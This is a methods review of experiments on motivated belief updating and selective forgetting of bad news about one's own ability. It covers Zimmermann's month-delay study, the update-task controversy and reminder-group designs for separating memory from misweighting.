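The design relies on people giving guesses they really believe are equally likely to be too high or too low. If someone thinks the answer has a 60% chance of being above their guess, they should give a "higher" message a 60% chance of being true, even if they have no motive to believe it. Thaler checked for skewed guesses and concluded that they did not produce the result.

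Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, then applied the method to news that is simply pleasant or unpleasant, such as how many children survive leukaemia, how many infants die and how happy other people are. The more than 1,500 participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, which rules out a preference for good news of much more than one point. The same study found a gap of 5.3 points for news that suited people's party and 8.5 points for news that they had done better than they expected. In separate surveys, most people predicted that good news about the world would make others happier but did not expect it to bias their judgement.

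So a pleasant message does not seem to be enough, and it probably also has to bear on the person's identity or self-image. This fits Barron's result on money and the neutral control in Eil and Rao's study. It does not explain why people in Coutts's experiment gave more weight to bad news about their own quiz scores. One difference is that Coutts told participants exactly how reliable each signal was, while Thaler asked them to judge the source, which may leave more room for wishful thinking.

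### The dispute over the update task

Psychologists have mostly used a different design, called the update task. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked people to estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as being robbed or developing Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they showed the person how often the misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances. Participants later estimated their chances again. Their estimates moved further towards the average after good news, when the average was lower than their first estimate, than after bad news, when it was higher.

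People gave their second estimates some time after seeing the averages, so forgetting could have produced this result. To check, Sharot and colleagues asked them afterwards what the averages had been, and found no sign that they remembered good news better. That makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. But a check like this should record the direction of each error as well as its size, because remembering a 30% risk as 20% is the same size of error as remembering it as 40%.

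The more serious objection is that the update task can class good news as bad. Suppose a woman believes that 30% of people develop a certain disease and that her own risk is half the average, or 15%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is really 20%, so she sensibly cuts her own estimate to 10%. But the update task classes the 20% as bad news because it is higher than her 15%. Since her estimate fell, she appears to be refusing to accept bad news.

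Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact. Their simulations showed that unbiased people could produce it, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments, which they analysed in several ways. They conceded that every available analysis had important weaknesses. Barron reports that Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias survives these criticisms.

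In *Optimism Where There Is None*, Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn (2022) ran three versions of the task, with 300 people in all, on life events that are neither good nor bad. People still appeared to update asymmetrically, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. An optimistic motive can't explain an asymmetry about neutral events. The task therefore can't show an optimistic bias without a neutral comparison, though people may still have such a bias about illness or crime. Barron describes a near-consensus among psychologists that people favour good news, and much of that consensus is based on this task.

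The economists' designs avoid the problem because the experimenter sets how reliable the signal is. If a signal that someone is in the top half is right three times in four, it is good news for everyone who wants to be in the top half, whatever they believed before.

### Why the results differ

Of the eleven economic studies Barron counted, including the urn experiment, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news and five found no difference. Barron checked the number of possible outcomes, people's priors and whether they formed those priors themselves or received them from the experimenter, but none of these neatly explained the differences. Coutts's suggestion about the mix of signals fits a few of the studies, since good and bad signals were balanced in those by Möbius and colleagues and by Eil and Rao, and favourable signals were rarer in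 one that found the opposite. But these studies also differed in many other ways, so a better approach is to vary one thing at a time within a single experiment.

One factor may be whether people expect to find out the truth. An inflated belief is pleasant to hold, but it leads to disappointment if they learn the real answer an hour later. Drobner (2022) tested this in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*. According to *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, the dissertation that includes the experiment, participants updated optimistically about their own rank when they did not expect to learn it soon, and neutrally when they were about to learn it. This could explain some of the null results. Barron's participants, for example, knew they would get feedback at the end of the session, although the choice of an urn may not have mattered to their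 self-image anyway.

*Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024) compares how people respond to real and hypothetical signals. In the hypothetical control condition, people could say what they would believe after each signal without taking it as a verdict on themselves. This design can keep the event, the prior and the strength of the evidence the same, which is hard when the control is a robot or a stranger. Kozakiewicz found a strong asymmetry between responses to good and bad news after real feedback, and the comparison with the control suggests that the feelings the signal produces cause it. People may pay less attention to a hypothetical signal, but that should weaken their response to both kinds of news and would not by itself favour good news.

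### Choosing the event, the control and the benchmark

These results suggest that a new study should use an event about the participant's own ability, since neither money nor pleasant news about the world reliably produces a bias. The event should also be true for about half of the participants, such as being in the top half of a group rather than the top 15%. Good and bad signals are then about equally common, so a habit of underweighting the rarer kind can't be mistaken for motivated bias. Showing all the signals at once, or giving only one, also reduces the influence of their order. If it isn't clear that people care about the event, a small pilot with Thaler's method could test this.

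Even with a balanced event, more able people get more good news, so if they also update differently from others, this could look like a difference in how people respond to good and bad news. Coutts found weak evidence that people with higher quiz scores gave more weight to good news but not to bad news. The analysis should therefore compare people with the same true rank.

Choosing a control is harder. One option is a stranger's score, but people usually have lower priors about strangers than about themselves, and Coutts found some evidence that updating varies with the prior. A computer draw whose probability equals the participant's own stated prior would remove this difference, although people may be more confident in a known probability than in a guess about themselves. Hypothetical signals avoid both problems, so they seem the best choice if the budget allows only one control.

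The benchmark depends on the claim. Comparing people's beliefs with Bayes' rule is enough to show that they updated incorrectly. To show that they did so because they wanted to believe something, researchers need to compare their response with how they treat neutral news, as Coutts argues, because people depart from Bayes' rule even when they have no stake in the answer. To measure forgetting, researchers need to compare later beliefs with the ones people held on the day they got the news, even if those were already wrong. Zimmermann found only a weak asymmetry immediately after the news, so welcome and unwelcome news started out with similar effects in that study.

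Finally, the experimenter has to decide what participants will learn and when. If participants expect to see their true rank at the end of the first session, they may have little reason to protect their beliefs, and once they have seen it, the experimenter no longer has an uncertain belief to track over the next month. Payment can also reveal their rank. Under Zimmermann's formula, anyone who reported something other than 50% can work out from the payment which half they are in. It is safer to delay any payment that depends on rank until after the last belief question, and to tell every group the same thing about when they will learn their rank.

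## Letting time pass and comparing good news with bad

Researchers can measure how much news changes people's beliefs on the day they receive it, then measure those beliefs again later to see how much of the change lasts. Zimmermann did this at the University of Bonn in early 2016 with 339 people, most of them students.

### A month between the news and the question

Participants solved ten Raven matrices, puzzles in which they pick the piece that completes a pattern. Zimmermann told them that such puzzles are often used to measure intelligence, and put each of them in a group with nine people who had taken the test earlier. Participants estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, and then their chance of holding each rank. Zimmermann needed the rank estimates to calculate the Bayesian benchmark, because someone who expects to come first should react differently to losing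 a comparison than someone who expects to come fifth.

Participants then saw three random comparisons, like the student in the opening example. Beating at least two of the three counted as good news, and anything less as bad news. What happened next depended on the condition:

- 178 people stated their belief again in the same session.
- 109 people stated it again a month later.
- 52 people received no news at all and stated their belief again a month later.

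About half of the 178 participants answered straight after the news. The others first spent 15 minutes counting zeros in tables and making an investment choice. The wait made no detectable difference. According to Zimmermann's appendix, bad news moved people's beliefs by 13 points straight away and by 15 points after the wait, while good news moved them by 10 and 12 points. Any change in the effect of bad news in this experiment therefore takes longer than 15 minutes to appear.

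Everyone had signed up for two sessions a month apart, knowing that chance would decide whether they had to attend the second. If only the people who answered late had needed to be willing to come twice, they might have differed from the rest. Those who returned had no warning that they would have to judge their rank again. This matters because people in a later treatment who knew the question was coming retained bad news better.

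### Why the news has to be partly luck

If Zimmermann had told people their ranks, those who got good news would have been better at the test than those who got bad news. A difference in how the two groups' beliefs changed over the month could then have come from ability, because people who score well may also remember more, whatever the news was.

Picking the comparisons at random weakens this link. Nine people make 84 possible sets of three. For someone who came fifth, 50 of those sets contain at least two people who scored lower, so the same score brings good news about 60% of the time and bad news about 40%. The same calculation gives the chances for every rank.

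| Rank in the group of ten | Chance of good news |
|---|---|
| 1st or 2nd | 100% |
| 3rd | 92% |
| 4th | 77% |
| 5th | 60% |
| 6th | 40% |
| 7th | 23% |
| 8th | 8% |
| 9th or 10th | 0% |

Luck doesn't affect whether people at the very top or bottom of the ranking get good or bad news. Someone who came first or second beats at least two of any three other people, so they never get bad news, and someone who came ninth or tenth never gets good news. These four ranks can't be used to compare good news with bad at equal ability, so the comparison depends mostly on the middle ranks. A signal that is right three times in four for everyone, like the one in *Managing Self-Confidence*, would avoid the problem because people of every rank could receive either kind of news.

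### Four averages and one difference

Zimmermann's main result comes from four averages of the normalised belief change, in percentage points.

| | Same day | A month later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 10.8 (85 people) | 11.1 (53 people) | +0.3 |
| Bad news | 14.2 (93 people) | 3.8 (55 people) | −10.4 |

The difference-in-differences is therefore −10.4 − 0.3 = −10.7 points. A regression produces the same number and also says how precise it is:

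normalised belief change = α + β × bad + γ × month + δ × (bad × month) + error

Here "bad" is 1 for people with bad news and 0 for people with good news, and "month" is 1 for people who answered a month later and 0 for the rest. Both are 0 for people with good news who answered on the day, so α is their average, 10.8. β is how much further bad news moved people than good news did on the day, 3.4. γ is the change in the effect of good news over the month, 0.3. If the effect of bad news had changed by the same amount, its average after a month would have been 10.8 + 3.4 + 0.3 = 14.5. It was 3.8, so δ is 3.8 − 14.5 = −10.7.

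The standard error of δ is 4.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to −2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the people with good news, because the standard error of the change is 3.6 for good news and 2.5 for bad news, and √(2.5² + 3.6²) is 4.4. There is therefore strong evidence that bad news lost much of its effect, but weaker evidence that good news kept its effect. The data are compatible with a fall of almost seven points after good news, which is more than half of its original effect.

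Zimmermann then controlled for a person's rank and Bayesian benchmark, which gives a δ of −11.4 with a standard error of 4.1. The strictest version allows each rank its own average on the day and its own change over the month, so δ comes only from comparing people of equal rank who received different news. Here δ is −18.1, with a standard error of 7.7. This supports the direction of the result but is too imprecise to show that the effect is larger in magnitude than −10.7.

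People who answered right after the news had changed their beliefs by 11.8 points on average, compared with about 20 under Bayes' rule, so they were underreacting before they had time to forget anything.

### When everyone becomes more confident

Reversing the sign after bad news can make a general rise in confidence look like forgetting of bad news. Suppose everyone's confidence rises by five points over the month for a reason unrelated to the news, perhaps because they forget how hard the puzzles were. The movement after good news then grows by five points and the movement after bad news shrinks by five. The difference-in-differences is −10, even though nobody has forgotten any of the comparisons.

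Zimmermann included the 52 people who received no news to check for this kind of drift, and found none. A month later, 33% of them gave a higher answer than before, 31% gave a lower one, and the rest did not change. The average rose by 0.2 points. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so one person's change is weak evidence about that person's memory.

This check is not decisive. With about 50 people and swings of that size, the average has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the true drift could be nearly five points in either direction. If people forgot 40% of both kinds of news and everyone's confidence also rose by 4.7 points, the late averages would be within a tenth of a point of the 11.1 and 3.8 that Zimmermann found. Correcting the result for the drift in the control group barely changes it, from −10.7 to −10.3, but raises the standard error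 from 4.4 to about 6.6, because any error in the drift estimate counts twice.

A drift that large would be close to the limit of what the control group's data allow, and Zimmermann's separate memory test is also evidence against equal forgetting. But the belief data alone don't rule it out. Anyone repeating the experiment should make the no-news control group about as large as the other groups, because the main result depends heavily on it.

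### What can happen during the month

Researchers can use a group that receives no news to account for anything that affects everyone, such as exam results that arrive in the same weeks, but not for what people do because of the news. A student who has just lost three comparisons might take an intelligence test online or ask a friend who is sure to be kind. Her belief would then recover because of new evidence, reliable or not, and she might still remember the comparisons perfectly well. Researchers could easily check for this by asking people at the second session whether they had looked for other information.

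Participants may also forget their prior, even though the experimenter has a record of it. Zimmermann notes that people might forget both the news and the belief they held before it, and replace that earlier belief with a more optimistic one. Simple forgetting can only return a belief to the prior, whereas this could make it more optimistic than the prior.

Who returns for the follow-up can also bias the results. Suppose 100 people with a prior of 50% receive bad news. Later, 40 remember it and report 25%, while 60 have forgotten it and report 50%, so the average is 40%. If half of those who remember don't return because the test upsets them, the average among those who do return is 44%, and forgetting looks more common than it was.

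Zimmermann took several steps to prevent this. Participants received all their money at the second session and knew that attending it was worth at least €25. They left the first session with the date on a slip of paper and later got two email reminders. Anyone who still missed the second session could answer online within 24 hours. Of the 161 people due to return, only two did not.

### Points lost and shares lost

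Even with random news and perfect attendance, the difference-in-differences depends on how far each kind of news moved people at first. In the earlier example, bad news had the smaller effect, so equal forgetting made it seem better remembered. The error reverses when bad news has the larger effect. If bad news first moves people by 20 points and good news by 16, and 30% of people forget their news whichever kind it was, the effect of bad news shrinks by 6 points and that of good news by 4.8. The difference-in-differences is then −1.2 points, which looks like selective forgetting of bad news.

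Econometricians know a general form of this problem. A difference-in-differences analysis normally assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cause under study. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the methods, points out that if this assumption holds for an outcome in its original units, it generally won't hold for the outcome's logarithm. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption holds under every change of scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average.

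The review names random assignment as the main exception, and a memory experiment randomly assigns both the news people receive and when they are questioned. This protects the estimate of how a month affects people who received bad news, but not the comparison with good news, because the two kinds of news had already changed people's beliefs by different amounts before the month began.

In Zimmermann's data, bad news moved people 3.4 points further than good news on the day. If everyone forgot the same share of both kinds, the difference-in-differences would be −3.4 times that share, and so only −3.4 even if they forgot everything. Differences in the starting effects therefore can't explain a result of −10.7.

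Ratios deal with the problem more directly. After a month, the effect of good news was 103% of its original size (11.1 out of 10.8), and the effect of bad news was 27% (3.8 out of 14.2). The gap of 76 percentage points has a standard error of about 36, estimated from the standard errors of the four averages, so the ratios also support the conclusion, though not by a wide margin.

Zimmermann also reran the analysis with only the 143 people whose three comparisons all pointed the same way. The difference-in-differences grew to −16.3 points, about 50% larger than in the full sample. The news had also moved these people's beliefs further to begin with, so the larger figure doesn't show that people forget harsher news faster. The effect of bad news fell from 20.8 points to 4.9, so 24% of it remained, almost the same share as in the full sample. Good news again retained 103% of its initial effect.

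Ratios become useless when the first movement is small, because dividing two points by an uncertain three could give almost any result. They are also unaffected by the choice of scale only if people forget outright. If a belief instead slides back gradually, losing 40% of its movement in log odds, someone who had gone from 50% to 75% keeps 64% of the movement in percentage points, while someone who had gone from 50% to 90% keeps 72%. It seems best to report both the points and the shares, and to be wary of a result that appears in only one of them.

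### Does a fading belief mean a fading memory?

Zimmermann's four averages measure beliefs, so calling the loss "forgetting" requires a further inference. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) justifies that inference with the general principle that if people receive no new information between two questions, any change in their answers "must, by construction, originate from memory". Differences in how people understand or weigh the information should already appear in the first answer.

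In their experiment, each participant guessed whether a random review would be positive for each of three imaginary products. Participants first learned that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the prior was 50%. For one product they also saw a statistic, such as 4 out of 13 selected reviews being positive. For another they read a story, a single review with several sentences about the reviewer's experience, such as a bad evening at a sushi restaurant with a rude waiter. For the third they saw nothing more. Participants guessed again the next day.

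| | Same day | A day later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 68% |

The difference-in-differences is 9.1 points, with a standard error of 1.3. Statistics also lost a larger share of their effect than stories did. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), likewise reports that statistics lost 73% of their effect within a day and stories 32%. Dropout was much higher than in Bonn, and the final sample of 985 was only 69% of the people the researchers invited back. This is less of a problem here than it would have been for Zimmermann, because each person saw both a story and a statistic, so anyone who dropped out was missing from both sides of the comparison.

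People who are asked twice may simply repeat their first answer. That seems to have been rare here. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to write down whatever they remembered about each product, only about 1.5% mentioned the belief they had stated the day before.

People's written answers also support the idea that memory was responsible. When the information was a story, 61% correctly recalled its type and whether it was positive or negative, compared with 27% when it was a statistic. Among people who recalled both correctly, the effects of stories and statistics had faded almost equally.

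One result fits less well. Positive statistics had a more lasting effect on beliefs than negative ones, even though people recalled the two equally well. The statistics were about an imaginary restaurant, so nobody's pride was at stake. People who had forgotten the numbers may have fallen back on a general impression that most reviews are favourable, which would sustain beliefs after positive statistics and undo the effect of negative ones. Whatever the reason, beliefs followed the pattern that Zimmermann found for intelligence, without a motive or any measured difference in memory. A delay experiment about ability would therefore be more convincing with a second version about something neutral, which Zimmermann's belief experiment lacked.

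The principle also has a gap, because people can think again about news they remember perfectly well. Graeber and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, that information may take time to sink in, so the first answer does not capture its full effect. They saw little reason for people to keep pondering reviews of imaginary products, but people have more reason to keep thinking about a verdict on their own intelligence. A student might remember losing all three comparisons and decide, over several weeks, that ten puzzles can't measure intelligence or that she had slept badly. The 15-minute condition in Bonn makes quick excuses unlikely, but it doesn't test for ones that take weeks to form.

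Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, studied how beliefs change when no new information arrives. They asked 101 Americans how strongly pairs of things go together, such as immigration and crime or education and income, then showed each person made-up data that contradicted their answer. Participants answered again immediately and once more after playing Tetris for five minutes. More than half changed their answer at least slightly over the five minutes, but they showed no significant tendency to return to their original belief. Some said they had forgotten the data. Others said they had grown sceptical of it, or had moved closer to it after finding an explanation for the trend. Some of the changes were probably due to careless use of the slider, but these self-reports describe beliefs moving both toward and away from the data among people who still remembered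 it.

Two experiments from earlier sections support the same conclusion. In the main condition of the study by Kang and colleagues, people wanted to look at old evidence again more often when they felt unsure of their first answer (72%) than when they felt confident (56%). A second answer may therefore be a new judgement rather than a poorly remembered version of the first. In *The motivated memory of noise*, the people who played down their bad news could not have forgotten it, because they saw the message again at every stage.

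So the effect of bad news in Bonn may have faded because people forgot it, because they came to give it less weight, or both. To tell which, an experimenter has to show some participants the original comparisons again just before they answer.

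## Reminding one group of the earlier evidence

In the reminder design, a randomly chosen half of the participants see their original evidence again just before the late belief question. By then, the two groups should have forgotten about the same amount, and both have had the same month to make excuses or seek reassurance from friends. Any difference between their answers beyond chance therefore comes from the reminder.

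Any remaining gap between the reminder group's beliefs and the Bayesian benchmark is an updating error. The gap between the reminder group's beliefs and the no-reminder group's beliefs measures how much forgetting has changed beliefs. If that gap is larger after bad news than after good news, the difference is the effect of selective forgetting.

### A worked example

Suppose everyone starts at 50% and the signal is right three times in four, so full updating is 25 points in either direction. People who have good news in mind move 20 points, and people who have bad news in mind move 16. A month later, 90% still remember good news and 50% remember bad news. Those who forget return to 50%. Without a reminder, the average movement is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points after good news and 0.5 × 16 = 8 points after bad news.

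| | Good news | Bad news | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Reminder | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Gained from the reminder | 2 | 8 | −6 |

The reminder adds 8 points after bad news and 2 after good news. The 6-point difference is the *interaction* between the reminder and the kind of news, and it measures selective forgetting. An asymmetry of 4 points remains even with the evidence on the screen, so it comes from how people weigh the news. The 6 and 4 points add up to the 10-point asymmetry in the no-reminder group. Without a reminder group, an experimenter could have attributed all 10 points to memory or all 10 to judgement.

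Comparing both groups with the benchmark of full updating separates the effect of forgetting from that of underweighting. After bad news, the no-reminder group falls 17 points short of the benchmark (25 − 8), and the reminder group falls 9 points short (25 − 16). The 8 points recovered by the reminder are due to forgetting, and the remaining 9 are due to underweighting. After good news, the no-reminder group falls only 7 points short, with 2 due to forgetting and 5 to underweighting.

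This split depends on which problem we imagine correcting first. If people learned to weigh bad news properly but half of them still forgot it, their average movement would rise from 8 points to 12.5, a gain of only 4.5. Preventing the forgetting would then add 12.5. Better judgement adds less when it comes first because half of the group has forgotten the news. The reminder design corrects forgetting first, which gives the split of 8 and 9, because an experimenter can show people their evidence again but cannot easily make them follow Bayes' rule.

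The 6-point interaction also looks small beside the 40-percentage-point difference in how many people remember. Dividing the no-reminder average by the reminder average recovers the memory rates, 18/20 = 90% and 8/16 = 50%, so these shares are worth reporting alongside the points. They equal the true rates only if people who forget return to their prior. People who suspect that the news was bad because they can't remember it will not return to their prior, so strictly the design measures how forgetting affects beliefs rather than how many people forgot.

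### Adding a group that answers on the day

The reminder group shows how people treat the evidence a month later. They may have treated it differently when it was new, so the experimenter also needs a third randomly assigned group that states its beliefs on the day it receives the evidence. In the example, this group should average 20 points after good news and 16 after bad news, the same as the reminder group.

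Suppose instead that after bad news the group measured on the day moves 16 points, the reminder group 12 and the no-reminder group 6. The reminder has not fully restored the original beliefs. The no-reminder group is now 19 points short of full updating. Of those points, 9 were missing from the start, 6 were lost during the month but recovered with the reminder, and 4 were lost during the month and not recovered even when people saw the evidence again. Without the group measured on the day, the experimenter would have added the 4 to the 9 and concluded that people had underweighted the news by 13 points from the start.

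People may have lost those 4 points because they came to distrust the test, forgot how reliable the signal was (if the reminder left that out), or received other evidence in the meantime, such as a good exam mark. Some may also have clicked past the reminder. In the original example, if a fifth of the reminder group ignored the screen, the group's average after bad news would be 14.4 points instead of 16, and the experimenter would count the missing 1.6 points as underweighting. Having people type the result back before they answer largely prevents this. If the reminder fully restores beliefs after good news but not after bad news, boredom or a general loss of faith in the test becomes a less likely explanation.

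The reminder group could also move further than the group measured on the day, say 20 points against 16 after bad news. The reminder would then have done more than bring back a memory. If the no-reminder group moves 8 points, as in the original example, the gap between the two late groups is 12 points, which overstates the 8-point effect of forgetting by 4.

Finding no difference between these two groups is weak evidence that none exists. In the month-long Bonn experiment, the change in the effect of bad news between groups of 93 and 55 people had a standard error of 2.5 points. A comparison of groups that size would often fail to detect a 4-point shortfall, so the researcher should report a confidence interval for the difference and not just a significance test.

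### Remembering the message but not its reliability

A reminder can also cover only part of the evidence. In *The motivated memory of noise*, all participants see their message about their relative intelligence again at every stage, but in the second stage only some are also reminded how informative it is. Participants report how informative they think the message is and state a belief about their own intelligence.

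In the earlier log-odds formula, memory of the signal is fixed at 1 for everyone, and people can misremember only the signal's informativeness. According to the paper's abstract, people who saw no reminder of the informativeness misremembered it in a self-serving way. They rated negative messages as less informative and kept a better image of themselves.

The effect on beliefs could be large. As in the earlier tables, someone who starts at 50% and comes to treat bad news as right three times in five, rather than three in four, says 40% instead of 25%. If the reminder repeated only the message, the reminder group would make this 15-point error too, and the experimenter would class it as an updating error.

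Additional treatments made the messages less informative, to the point where a positive message should count as bad news. This happens when a message is wrong more often than it is right. Suppose a message saying "upper half" is right only 40% of the time. People in the lower half then receive it more often than people in the upper half, so someone who starts at 50% should go down to 40%. If they remember the message as right 60% of the time, they go up to 60% instead. Participants in these treatments tended to overstate how informative positive messages were when they should have read them as bad news.

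These treatments make a general dislike of feedback an unlikely explanation, because people who wanted to dismiss the exercise would have played down positive messages too. They are weaker evidence against ordinary forgetting, because a person who cannot remember a reliability figure may guess something in the middle. That lowers a high figure and raises a low one, even if the person has no motive to distort the figure. The most useful comparison is therefore between positive and negative messages that are equally informative.

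It is also unclear whether "forgetting" is the right word. Someone who vaguely remembers the figure may settle on the most comfortable value, or may first decide what to believe about themselves and then describe the message to match. A reminder of the reliability would prevent both of these as well as forgetting. The experiment shows that leaving out the reminder lets people protect their self-image, but we cannot tell from the gap between the groups how they do it.

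### Changing how much people can forget

Experiments that use news about intelligence have to separate the effects of motives, judgement and memory. *Associative Memory and Belief Formation* (Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann, 2020) almost completely removed the effects of motives and judgement. Participants guessed the values of twelve imaginary companies. Each company started at 100, and each piece of good news added 10 while each piece of bad news subtracted 10. Participants had no reason to prefer a high value to a low one, and the arithmetic was easy.

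The experiment ran in two periods.

1. Participants saw up to three pieces of news about a company and stated its value, then did the same for the next company. These answers were off by only 0.4% on average, so there was almost no updating error to begin with.
2. They spent 15 minutes typing combinations of letters and numbers.
3. They saw one more piece of news for each of ten companies, and none for the other two, and stated all the values again.

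In the reminder group, participants saw their own first answer for a company just before the new piece of news. News worth 10 should move a guess by exactly 10. It moved guesses by about 11 among the 80 people who got no reminder, and by about 10 among the 50 who did. The difference was statistically significant, and it appeared again when different participants stated how much they would pay for each company.

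Forgetting produced an overreaction here because each piece of news came with a story and a picture. All the good news about one company shared the same story, for instance about an advertising campaign with a celebrity, and all the bad news shared another. Seeing the story again helped people recall earlier news of the same kind. Enke and colleagues estimated that people recalled 91% of earlier news when the new story was the same and 59% when it was different. For example, a company with one good and one bad result is worth 100, and another good result raises its value to 110. But people recall the old good result more often than the old bad one, so if they count the new result in full, their average guess is about 113.

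Two variations support this explanation. When every piece of news had its own story, people no longer overreacted, although they forgot roughly as much as before. When the researchers swapped the stories, so that new good news came with the picture that had gone with old bad news, people moved their guesses by less than 8 points when the news justified 10. A reminder also brought this movement to 10. The reminder therefore reduced people's reactions in one condition and increased them in another, so it did not simply encourage everyone to answer more strongly.

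Enke and colleagues also varied how much there was to forget. Their estimates below apply to earlier news that the new story did not remind participants of.

| Condition | Share of earlier news forgotten |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes between the periods | 41% |
| 15 minutes, with a reminder | 1% |
| Three days between the periods | 68% |
| 15 minutes, repeated with new participants | 48% |
| No break between the periods | 43% |
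| 15 minutes, one company and eleven tasks about coloured shapes | 4% |

Removing the 15-minute break made little difference, but replacing eleven of the companies with coloured shapes almost eliminated the forgetting. People mostly seem to have mixed up similar companies, which psychologists call *interference*. This may help explain why bad news about intelligence had not faded after 15 minutes in the Bonn experiment. Each participant in that experiment had a single set of comparisons and nothing similar to confuse it with. Researchers who can't wait a month could try giving people several similar tests with separate results, although they would then be studying confusion between results as much as the fading of a single result.

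In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2022) later replaced the sums with noisy signals about whether a company was good or bad. Participants still overreacted to news when stories repeated, but not when every story was new. When groups of three bet on the companies, market prices reacted about twice as strongly to news if the stories repeated.

The neutral results also point to a risk in experiments about ability. Cheerful pictures or congratulations at the start of a follow-up session may remind participants of good results more than bad ones. Maier and Quint (2025) argue in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections* that such cueing and motivated recall can reinforce or offset each other. Both groups should therefore get the same neutral instructions before the belief question, with the evidence itself as the only difference.

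### What the reminder should show

The content of the reminder determines which errors it can remove, and so which ones the experimenter will later call updating errors.

| The reminder shows | What it restores | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | What the news was | People may have forgotten or played down its reliability |
| The signal and its reliability | All the evidence | People may give it the wrong weight |
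| The person's earlier posterior | The conclusion they drew | That conclusion may already have been wrong |

Enke and colleagues could use the earlier belief as the reminder because it was nearly always correct and contained everything a participant needed. Beliefs about ability are different. Someone who moved from 50% to 34% after bad news, when they should have moved to 25%, will probably say 34% again if they see that number. They may do so even if they have since decided that the test was worthless, so the reminder could hide a change of mind. Using this reminder also requires everyone to state a belief on the day they get the news, which may help them remember their conclusion for the next month.

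For most purposes, it is better to remind people of both the signal and its reliability. With enough participants, a researcher can run three late groups: one with no reminder, one that sees the signal, and one that sees the signal and its reliability. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of forgetting the news, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of misremembering how reliable it was.

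The reminder should also cover all the evidence. If the student in the opening example saw only the two comparisons she lost, not the one she won, she would have a worse picture than she had on the day. A partial reminder can also affect recall indirectly, since one loss may bring the other to mind, as the stories did for the companies. In Leung's model, making favourable signals easier to recall can even backfire, because a person who knows that good results come easily to mind may reasonably read a lack of them as a bad sign.

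Researchers must also choose whether to state the old result in full or leave a gap for the person to fill. In experiments on correcting fake news, students read true and false headlines and later saw reminders of them, each followed by a fact-checked version. Complete reminders repeated the whole headline, while partial ones left out the key detail and asked the student to supply it. When students had originally read the headlines twice, they remembered the corrected facts better after complete reminders. When they had read them only once and then done another task, partial reminders worked better. A further experiment suggested that the delay was not the main reason for this reversal, so the most likely reason is the number of readings.

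These experiments tested memory for corrections, so we can't infer from them which wording best restores a belief about oneself. But students recognised complete reminders much more often than they could fill the gaps in partial ones, so a partial reminder could seriously distort the test described here. A sentence such as "You scored below ___ of the three people" helps only those who can still recall the number. Suppose it restores the memory of half the people who had forgotten good news but only a fifth of those who had forgotten bad news. In the worked example, the averages with a reminder would be 19 points for good news and 9.6 for bad news, instead of 20 and 16. The interaction would shrink from 6 points to 0.6, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that people remember their bad news and give it little weight.

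So the main comparison needs a complete reminder. A partial reminder is still useful in an extra group, to see how much of the forgotten news a hint helps people recall.

### Counting the same news twice

A person who remembers losing two of three comparisons may mistake the reminder for news that they lost two of another three. With a signal that is right three times in four, this lowers their belief from 25% to 10%. The reminder group then changes its beliefs more than it should, and the gap between the groups looks like forgetting even if everyone remembered.

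Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles (2022), in *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall*, measured how readily people make this mistake. They showed about 1,000 online participants a series of comments on "The Dress", a photograph that some people see as black and blue and others as white and gold. Each series contained comments from eight or ten people, and one person's comment could appear up to six times. The repeats contained no new information, because the colour a person sees in this photograph stays the same. Participants then estimated how many people saw each colour, and they earned more for correct answers.

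When one person's comment appeared six times, participants counted about one person too many on that side. Sassine and colleagues explain this with a model in which the chance of recognising a sender is

own messages / (own messages + *r* × everyone else's messages)

where *r* measures how much the other messages interfere. They estimated *r* at 0.16. If one person comments six times and seven others comment once each, the chance is 6/7.12, or 84%. Participants therefore fail to recognise about 16% of the six comments, which adds just under one imaginary person to the count.

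Interference was stronger when participants did not know in advance what the question would be. People who return after a month and are unexpectedly asked about their rank are in the same position. Interference was also stronger among participants who saw the same colour as the person repeating the comment. Bolte and Fan found something similar for news about people's own performance on an intelligence test. Their results suggest that people may overlook the overlap between welcome signals, though the effect was too small to produce a significant asymmetry in updating. The effect disappeared when the subject did not affect participants' self-image.

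In the worked example, double counting would hide some of the selective forgetting, because only people who still remember their news can count it twice, and more people remember good news. If a fifth of those who remember count it twice, their beliefs go from 70% to 84% after good news and from 34% to 21% after bad news. The reminder group's averages rise to 22.6 points after good news and 17.3 after bad news, and the interaction falls from 6 points to 4.7. If people double count only good news, the interaction falls to 3.4 points.

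To check for this, researchers can show another group the same evidence twice, a few minutes apart, when hardly anyone can have forgotten it. If this group's beliefs shift further than those of people who saw the evidence once, repetition alone is changing beliefs. The check may miss some double counting, because people can probably recognise a result more easily after ten minutes than after a month. Researchers should therefore state in the reminder that it repeats the comparisons from the first session, and give the date of that session.

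After the belief question, the experimenter can also ask how many separate comparisons the person has received in total. Asking only whether anything was repeated is not enough, because in the experiment by Sassine and colleagues, up to 90% of participants noticed that some messages were repeated, but they still overcounted.

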